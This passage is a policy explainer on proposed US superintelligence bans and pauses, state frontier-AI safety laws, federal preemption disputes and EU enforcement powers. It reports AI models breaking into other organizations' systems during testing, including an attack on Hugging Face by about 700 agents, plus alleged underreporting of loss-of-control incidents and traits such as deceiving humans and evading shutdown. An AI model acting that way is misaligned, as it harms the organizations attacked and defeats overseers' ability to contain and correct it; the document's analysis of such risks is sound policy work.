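While the FRONTIER Act would let companies train frontier models until officials found an imminent danger, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt advanced AI development nationwide and let companies resume only with federal approval. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, roughly meaning AI that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

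Neither bill has left committee, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors can reintroduce them, but Trump would almost certainly veto either bill if Congress passed it. The day before Sanders introduced his bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

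### The pause and the licensing system after it

The House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Companies could still train smaller models. By the standard estimate, a model with 100 billion active parameters would reach the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens:

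10^25 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not already been released. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, so its length is hard to predict. An administration that disliked the pause could shorten it by hiring quickly and writing weak rules, while a Senate fight over the department's leadership could prolong it for years.

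After the pause, companies would work under a licensing system. They would have to submit plans before developing a covered model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Its secretary would adjust the compute threshold every year.

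### Two definitions of superintelligence

Press accounts of the ban differ, probably because its sponsors published two definitions. In Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In their September 23 announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The Standard's description of the House bill is close to the later definition.

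The September 3 wording might make a system illegal if it were only as good as people at many kinds of office work, while the later wording would require it to be better than people at most things. Neither summary specifies whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field, and a model could meet the average-adult standard years before the specialist one.

Both versions also ban AI capable of disempowering humanity, which includes overthrowing the federal government. A system with extreme ability in a narrow area such as hacking could meet this test without being better than people at most tasks.

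The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026) adds evading shutdown commands, launching unauthorized cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. It reports that the ban also covers owning or funding such systems. These traits could matter sooner than the definition of superintelligence, because some current models already have them.

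### One company on the first day of the pause

Suppose a company sells access to one model above the threshold and is training another, now on day 50 of the 100-day example run from the first section. That run has already used 6 × 10^25 operations, so the pause clearly covers the new model.

| Action | Released model | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep selling access | Apparently lawful, unless the model has a banned trait | Not applicable |
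| Release to the public | Already done | Unlawful |
| Train further, fine-tune or modify | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Store the weights | Apparently lawful, unless the model has a banned trait | Apparently lawful, unless the model has a banned trait |
| Use inside the company | Probably lawful | Uncertain; depends on whether "deploy" includes internal use |

The company could keep its released model online but could not retrain it to fix a flaw. It might have to add a separate classifier instead, as Anthropic did in June in response to a jailbreak. A classifier normally takes far less than 10^25 operations to train, so the pause would probably allow one.

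If the pause instead began on day 5, training the new model would have used only 6 × 10^24 operations. The company might argue that it could continue until the run crossed the threshold, a little more than three days later. Officials would presumably reply that a pause on developing advanced systems covers a run intended to produce one. In either case, the company could use its idle chips to serve customers or train smaller models.

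The ban on precursor traits could take the released model offline too. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid. The objection has force because the sponsors' announcement supports the bill by citing models that have hacked into computers, created new viruses and automated research. The department could remove a dangerous capability rather than destroy the whole system, but a company would still need to know whether it could lawfully operate the model in the meantime.

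### Prison, dissolution and exclusion from the industry

Company decision-makers, and individuals acting outside a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for certain reckless violations. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive intended to build superintelligence. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower maximum of ten years, for willfully breaking an emergency order. Employees without decision-making power could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, HK01 reports.

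A company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter. A rich developer could treat a daily fine as a business expense, but not dissolution. But officials might hesitate to dissolve a company that serves hundreds of millions of people, so executives could doubt the threat.

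### Limits on AI that improves AI

Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Representative Ro Khanna of California and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan have also proposed limits on such systems. Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Companies could keep building advanced AI under such an agreement if they met the standards, whereas Sanders and Casar want both countries to forbid superintelligence.

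Legislators who want to limit this kind of research must decide exactly what to forbid. The sponsors' announcement describes a halt to "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". A ban on that capacity could cover almost any good programming model, because the skills needed to repair payroll software are also useful for writing software that trains AI. A narrower rule about use could let a developer sell a programming model but not assign it to design a successor without human direction. Inspectors would then have to look closely at how the developer's researchers work.

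Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Amodei favors a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on later ones. If every other step took no time, that wait would allow 26 generations of models a year. The wait is useful mainly because it gives testers two weeks with each model before it influences the next.

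### The case for a pause

Supporters point to evidence that developers already have trouble controlling their models. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. The incidents did limited damage, and some began with a human error in setting up the test, so they are better evidence of weak containment than of approaching catastrophe. But a developer that cannot reliably contain today's models has given little reason to trust it with much stronger ones.

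If the worst fears about superintelligence are right, a mistaken pause is also easier to undo than a mistaken release. Congress can repeal a pause, but people who lost control of a superintelligent system might be unable to regain it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti, head of the advocacy group ControlAI, therefore argues against waiting for "another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026).

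A statute could also help companies that have trouble slowing down alone because they may lose customers and staff to a developer that doesn't. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Amodei took a similar position in February. OpenAI's leaders wrote on November 30 that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, and that shared standards would protect more cautious companies. They did not endorse this bill, but a pause that bound every American developer would remove much of the disadvantage they describe.

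In September, Sanders's office complained that companies had taken no "meaningful steps" to honor their promises to pause. That is less true now, because OpenAI halted some training that month and Anthropic has delayed its next run. But both companies chose how long to pause and can resume at any time.

A pause would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar, who also expects medical breakthroughs from AI, replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Existing models and smaller new ones would still provide benefits, but patients who needed a discovery that required a stronger model would have to wait.

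A pause would also restrict some of the research that might make it safe to resume. Alignment researchers often fine-tune models to test whether a training method makes them more honest or easier to correct. If the pause applied to this work as it does to other fine-tuning, researchers could do it only on models below 10^25 operations, and their results might not carry over to larger ones. An exemption for supervised safety research would help, although developers might label ordinary product work as safety research to get around the pause.

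In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes a permanent ban that applies only in the United States. He supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years, may be necessary. He was responding to the September 3 version of the bill, which defined superintelligence more broadly.

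### Whether foreign rivals would continue

Opponents say a long pause could end the American lead because Chinese developers would keep working. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere, but the domestic pause would not depend on other countries acting. Sanders told the Associated Press that Trump could work with China's president, Xi Jinping, as Ronald Reagan worked with Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear arms.

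Reagan negotiated while the United States still had its weapons. An American government that had already stopped its own companies would have less to offer China in return. Sanders could answer that a country that has stopped is more credible when it asks others to stop, and that Washington could threaten to resume.

People disagree partly because they fear different dangers. If nobody can control a superintelligence, an American one is about as dangerous as a Chinese one, and winning the race doesn't help. If developers can control it, the country that builds it first could gain enormous power, and an American pause would be a serious risk. A conditional law could reduce that risk by starting the pause only when China accepted comparable limits, but Chinese leaders could then delay the pause by refusing.

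### Whether Congress can define superintelligence

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so legislators cannot check a definition against an example. AI abilities are also uneven. A model may prove theorems that most mathematicians cannot and still fail to run a small shop. Courts would have to decide how many such failures keep a model below human level in "most domains".

Supporters can reply that the pause depends on training compute, which officials can estimate without agreeing on what intelligence is. The final approval process would then examine each model's abilities. This reply works well for the temporary pause but less well for the permanent ban, because criminal penalties depend on the contested words.

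A British bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security through its ability to displace or subvert human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition doesn't depend on a comparison with human intelligence. It is closer to what people fear, and it would not cover a harmless program that is brilliant at mathematics. Testers would still have to predict whether a system could overthrow a government, since they could not let it try.

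### What enforcement would require

Officials could monitor large training runs fairly easily by requiring records from data center owners and comparing them with what the chips were doing. Inspectors might need access to trade secrets, but banks and drug manufacturers already give regulators confidential records.

The ban on fine-tuning would be much harder to enforce. On December 1 Amazon announced Ergo, an open-weight model that anyone can modify. It uses 55 billion parameters for each token, so it would meet the 10^25 threshold if Amazon trained it on about 30 trillion tokens or more. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes roughly:

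6 × 5.5 × 10^10 × 10^8 = 3.3 × 10^19 operations

One H100 at 40% utilization could do that in less than a day. The model is too large for one chip's memory, so the user would rent a few dozen chips for a much shorter time. To catch every violation of this kind, officials would have to monitor ordinary cloud customers and perhaps owners of private computers.

Congress could make enforcement less intrusive by exempting fine-tuning below a certain amount of computing. But removing a model's safeguards takes little computing, so the exemption would also allow that, which the department would presumably want to prevent. The bill's supporters could accept imperfect enforcement against individuals, since a few hundred modified copies of an old model are less dangerous than a secret training run for a frontier model.

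### Constitutional challenges

**Free speech.** A developer could argue that training a model is expression, since the company writes the code and shapes how the model answers. Federal appeals courts held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that computer code can be protected speech. But the *Corley* court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the software did rather than any idea it expressed.

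The government could defend the pause in the same way. It would have to show that the rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A limit on very large training runs has a good chance of passing that test, but a ban on all fine-tuning is less likely to pass because it could stop a newspaper from adapting a model to its own style or a church from adapting one to its teachings.

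**Taking of property.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A company with a half-trained model could claim that a pause had made billions of dollars of work worthless. Courts usually weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. In 2002 the Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* that a 32-month pause on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. In 1887 it let Kansas ban brewing without compensating a brewer whose property lost most of its value.

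Those rulings favor the government as long as the pause is temporary and companies keep their chips and weights. A company would have a stronger claim for compensation if officials destroyed a model that was lawful when built. Congress could reduce the legal risk by paying for such losses, though the cost might be very high.

**Delegation of power.** Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law, but it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for giving an agency too much discretion since 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a telephone subsidy program against such a challenge. The AI bill sets an initial threshold and describes the dangers the department must prevent, which would help the government defend it in court. The government's case would be stronger if Congress also listed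 the factors the secretary must consider when changing the threshold.

Vague wording may be a bigger constitutional problem. The government cannot imprison people under a criminal law so unclear that they have to guess what it forbids. An engineer can count the operations used to train a model, but may not know whether the model "exceeds" humans in most domains. Congress could limit prison terms to people who train a model using more than a published number of operations or ignore a written order about a particular system.

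### From nuclear monopoly to nuclear licensing

Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear law is the main American precedent for putting a whole technology under federal control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government a monopoly over reactors and the material that fuels them. It also made much nuclear information secret from the moment someone produced it. Private companies could work as contractors but could not own a power reactor.

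By 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower was promoting peaceful nuclear power, and American companies wanted to build plants. Congress replaced the federal monopoly on nuclear power with licensing in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. A company first needed a construction permit and later an operating license, and opponents could ask for a hearing. The government owned the reactor fuel until a 1964 law allowed private ownership. Nuclear weapons remained a federal monopoly.

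The Sanders-Casar bill resembles the 1954 act. It would license useful systems and permanently ban the most dangerous ones, and its review before development and approval before release correspond roughly to a reactor's construction permit and operating license. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission could let a company start building a reactor near Detroit before the company had settled every safety question. The company risked never getting an operating license. An AI developer with an approved plan could face the same risk after spending billions on training.

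The precedent also helps answer the objection about delegated power. Congress told the commission to protect public health and safety and left most of the technical standards to its experts, and courts accepted that arrangement. The free speech question is less settled. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it.

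However, the government already owned nearly all American nuclear facilities in 1946, because it had built them during the war, whereas private companies own today's frontier models. Congress gave the nuclear industry a new freedom in 1954, but it would have to take away one that the AI industry already has.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, a bill closer to the 1946 model. It would set up a federal testing program for advanced AI. Under the text on congress.wiki, the program would have to develop options, including possible nationalization, for managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise.

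Nuclear material is also easier to control than AI. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but they have many ordinary uses, and a copy of a model's weights fits on a few portable drives. Reactor inspectors know broadly what an accident would look like, while AI testers have to look for abilities that may appear only in certain conditions and that a model might hide.

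The early monopoly did not keep nuclear technology exclusively American for long. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, partly with the help of spies, and Britain followed in 1952. Licensing later became very slow. American regulators approved no new power reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs, weak demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also discouraged companies from applying. People who want a long halt to advanced AI might welcome a similar delay, but those who want only a short pause would need firm deadlines in the statute.

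## State laws and the dispute over federal preemption

Three states have enacted safety laws for frontier models, while Congress has passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor a pause on advanced AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 begin to apply in January 2027. The Trump administration and some members of Congress want federal law to preempt state laws like these.

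### Three laws from one template

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and would have made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics had argued that the bill's compute threshold could eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones with worrying abilities. State legislators then shifted their focus from liability to transparency. On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower and much less strict bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener.

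New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the act's text with California's. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. The Illinois law closely follows those of California and New York but adds a yearly independent audit, which no state had required before.

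| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the most duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents | California's core duties, plus filing disclosures with the state | California's core duties, plus an independent audit every year |
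| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |

Companies that train a model above the compute threshold but fall below the revenue line have lighter duties, mainly reporting on new models and incidents. None of the three laws requires a company to get approval before training or releasing a model.

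The laws differ more in their details. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident in California, or 24 hours if lives are in danger, but only 72 hours in New York. It can satisfy both states by meeting the shorter deadline. New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services write rules, so its requirements could change without another vote of the legislature. Illinois bars its cities from adopting their own AI rules, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Trump administration would like to place a similar restriction on states, including Illinois.

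The fines are small for a large developer, since a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. The laws depend more on publicity and on the legal risk a company takes if it breaks a published promise.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose what they have done, and gives officials some ability to check. Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), calls the law a critical first step but argues that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

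Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Companies send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymized summary every year from 2027. Until the first summary appears, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported.

The most important test so far was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The statute counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the state, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, but nobody was hurt. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

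OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The change would extend the law to the stage where the Hugging Face attack began.

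California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which can apply to any kind of business. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

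OpenAI replies that it has worked openly to understand the problem and that the suit singles it out over something every major lab has found. No court has decided who is right. But if the figure of 80 is accurate, it suggests investigators had to use subpoenas to learn about events that a broader reporting law would have revealed.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 for each violation of the competition law by each defendant, so he would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53. The other remedies could matter much more, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the practices at issue, while SB 53 provides only for fines.

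### Independent verification and Newsom's order

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed California's SB 813, which creates a state process for recognizing independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use the same kind of outside assessor. Under SB 813, hiring an IVO is voluntary, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, so a company that expects a bad assessment can avoid one. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

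Nine days later Newsom issued an order to speed up both laws. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for IVOs and until December 1, 2027, to complete its first tasks under the auditor law. It also told the agency to consult experts on four possible amendments to California's safety laws:

- Large developers would have IVOs working inside their labs.
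- IVOs would set the standards for checking companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.
- Frontier models would need a "kill switch" that an IVO tests regularly.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would cover more cases of lost control.

The recommendations, released on November 18, went further. State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state could also cap recursive self-improvement, which would be the first legal power in the United States to limit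 the speed of a developer's research.

The panel also suggested that officials might assign auditors to developers rather than let developers choose their own. Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so the labs keep working with them. Assigned auditors would have less reason to worry about losing a client.

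Newsom can set deadlines for his agencies, but he cannot amend SB 53 by order. The legislature can take up new bills starting on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will decide in 2027 whether to sign them. Two of the panel's main ideas, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, were in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### Why a president cannot preempt state law by order

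The Constitution places itself, treaties, and federal laws made under it above state law, but it does not list executive orders. A president's order can override a state rule only if the order carries out a power that the Constitution or an act of Congress provides. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that they need authority from Congress to do so.

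Trump turned to an executive order because Congress had refused to preempt state AI laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on those laws, on a motion by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and a second attempt to legislate preemption also failed that year. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

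The order uses three indirect methods. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, asked agencies such as the Federal Communications Commission to consider preemptive rules, and threatened to withhold states' broadband funding. The lawsuits are lawful, but a judge still has to find a legal flaw in the state law. An agency can issue preemptive rules only if a statute gives it power over AI, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia have objected to the commission's efforts.

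The money comes from a $42.5 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) it must state them clearly and they must relate to the program's purpose. A state could argue that Congress never mentioned AI laws and that the executive cannot add the condition itself. The administration's best reply is that the Commerce Department has some discretion over money left after the networks are paid for. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue.

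Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the administration's campaign in June as stalled in the courts, but it listed only threats and formal objections, not court rulings. The order has not obviously deterred the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted a stricter law seven months later. Lawyers at Skadden warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act.

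### What the commerce clause forbids

A federal lawsuit against a state AI law would probably rely on the commerce clause, which lets Congress regulate trade among the states. Courts have long held that it also limits what states may do when Congress has not acted. A state generally may not favor its own businesses over those from other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), it also may not impose a burden on interstate trade that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits.

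The three frontier laws do not seem to favor local companies. California's law falls most heavily on Californian firms, and the other two apply the same thresholds to every developer. The government would therefore have to argue that the burden is excessive, or that one state is regulating conduct in another. New York's law, for example, can affect how a company in San Francisco documents a model it trains in Texas.

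That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all the affected farmers were in other states, but the court rejected their challenge, refusing to strike down a law merely because it changes behavior elsewhere. Publishing a safety framework is probably less burdensome than rebuilding barns, but the benefits of the AI laws are harder to measure because they are meant to prevent disasters that have not happened.

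The shutdown power that Newsom's panel recommended would be easier to challenge. If a California official ordered a company to switch off a model, users in the other 49 states could lose it too. Americans lost access to two models in this way under the export-control order of June 2026, although it restricted only foreigners. California could answer that the danger would also cross state lines. It would have a stronger case if it limited orders to companies' activities in their California labs, or to sales within the state.

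Congress does not face these limits. It can use its commerce power to preempt state AI laws, provided it regulates companies rather than giving orders to state legislatures. The Supreme Court drew that distinction in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting. A moratorium without federal rules, like the one in the 2025 budget bill, would be more open to challenge on this ground than a statute that replaces state duties with federal ones.

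### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models but still let them regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. Both the preemption and the auditing duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

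The line between building and using a model matters because much of the danger now appears before release. OpenAI was still testing its models when they attacked Hugging Face, so the clause would have barred a new state law on that kind of testing. The clause also reached beyond catastrophic risk. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said it would cover a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, and parts of another on labeling AI-generated content.

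The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, has a narrower preemption clause with no expiry date. According to a summary from Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing duties on developers related to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The clause is meant to override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. It would preserve general laws that apply to every business, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' control over their own purchasing.

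Under that wording, the training-data law would probably survive, as would moratoria on data centers, which concern land and electricity. Bonta could probably still sue OpenAI under the competition law. California's proposed shutdown power is less certain to survive, because the summary does not mention state shutdown orders. Developers could argue that this power would interfere with the federal emergency procedure, even if the clause does not name state shutdown powers.

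States would lose the power to write the rules, but their attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored a duty for 30 days could therefore be fined up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for the whole violation under SB 53.

In November, Trahan proposed to displace only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one, which lawyers call a floor. This would let California adopt the 48-hour deadline for incident reports that Newsom's panel recommends, as long as the federal deadline was no shorter. The July clause is a ceiling, which would prevent California from setting any deadline of its own.

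Judges may find "less stringent" difficult to apply when laws differ in several ways. For example, a state might require faster reports than Congress does, but from fewer companies. Judges could compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time, and comparing each duty separately would let a state keep its strictest provisions. Obernolte's hesitation over the change is understandable, because a floor gives companies federal duties without sparing them from different state ones.

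### The case for one rule and the case for many

Supporters of a national rule can point out that a frontier developer trains one model and sells it everywhere. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard, so legislators in Sacramento could in effect set policy for Texans, who cannot vote them out. Only federal officials can negotiate with foreign governments, and they also have classified intelligence about how those governments might use a model. A state that ordered a shutdown would lack much of that intelligence.

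For now, the cost of complying with several state laws is a weaker argument for preemption. The three frontier laws share most of their definitions, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), however, warn of an emerging patchwork in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford to file three similar reports. Costs would rise if states disagreed on something basic, for instance if California capped the use of AI in AI research and New York required a different kind of limit. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts could add more variation.

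State officials answer that the alternative to state law has been no law at all. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," Pritzker said before he signed SB 315, according to the Daily Herald. Newsom argues that California's policy "should be the national baseline", as quoted in TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. States have also moved quickly to correct mistakes. The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in SB 53 in the law's seventh month, and California had a detailed proposal to close it within another four months.

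Ziosi and colleagues think California's experience can supply evidence for federal policy. Illinois's audits could do the same once they begin in 2028. But if every developer follows the strictest state's rules nationwide, researchers will have no unaffected state to compare with the regulated ones. They can still learn whether companies write useful reports and whether auditors find real problems.

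The choice therefore depends on what Congress offers in return. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state protections without replacing them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would replace them with stronger penalties and duties, but states could not fix a gap that Congress overlooked. Trahan's floor would let states fix such gaps, but companies would not get the single standard they want. The three-year limit in the June draft was another possible compromise because it would have forced Congress to return to the subject, but if Congress had failed to agree, the federal audits would have lapsed along with the preemption.

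States may act before the preemption dispute is settled. In November, Democrats gained six governorships and took full control of six more state governments. Lau and colleagues expect states may move faster than Congress.

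## How the European Union, China and the United Kingdom regulate large AI projects

Since August 2026, European Union officials have had the power to order a frontier model off the market. American legislators are still debating whether officials should have that power. China makes companies register chatbots before the public can use them, and the United Kingdom relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing.

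### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. Its strictest rules for models cover those with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or widely used that they could seriously harm health, safety or society across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

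A company can try to show that a model above the threshold isn't that capable. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold, and it can raise or lower the threshold without a new statute. The FRONTIER Act would let American officials raise their threshold but not lower it.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Developers reserve chips long in advance, so they usually know before training begins. The 100-day example run from the first section would cross early:

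10^25 ÷ (1.2 × 10^26) × 100 days ≈ 8 days

The Commission should therefore hear about such a run near its start, but the company can continue without waiting for an answer.

The company must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

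A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Signatories promise, for example, to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, while California normally allows 15 days for a critical safety incident. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must find its own way to prove it meets them.

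### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents from a developer. If the documents are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model, including by accessing its source code. The Commission can then tell the company to fix a problem, restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

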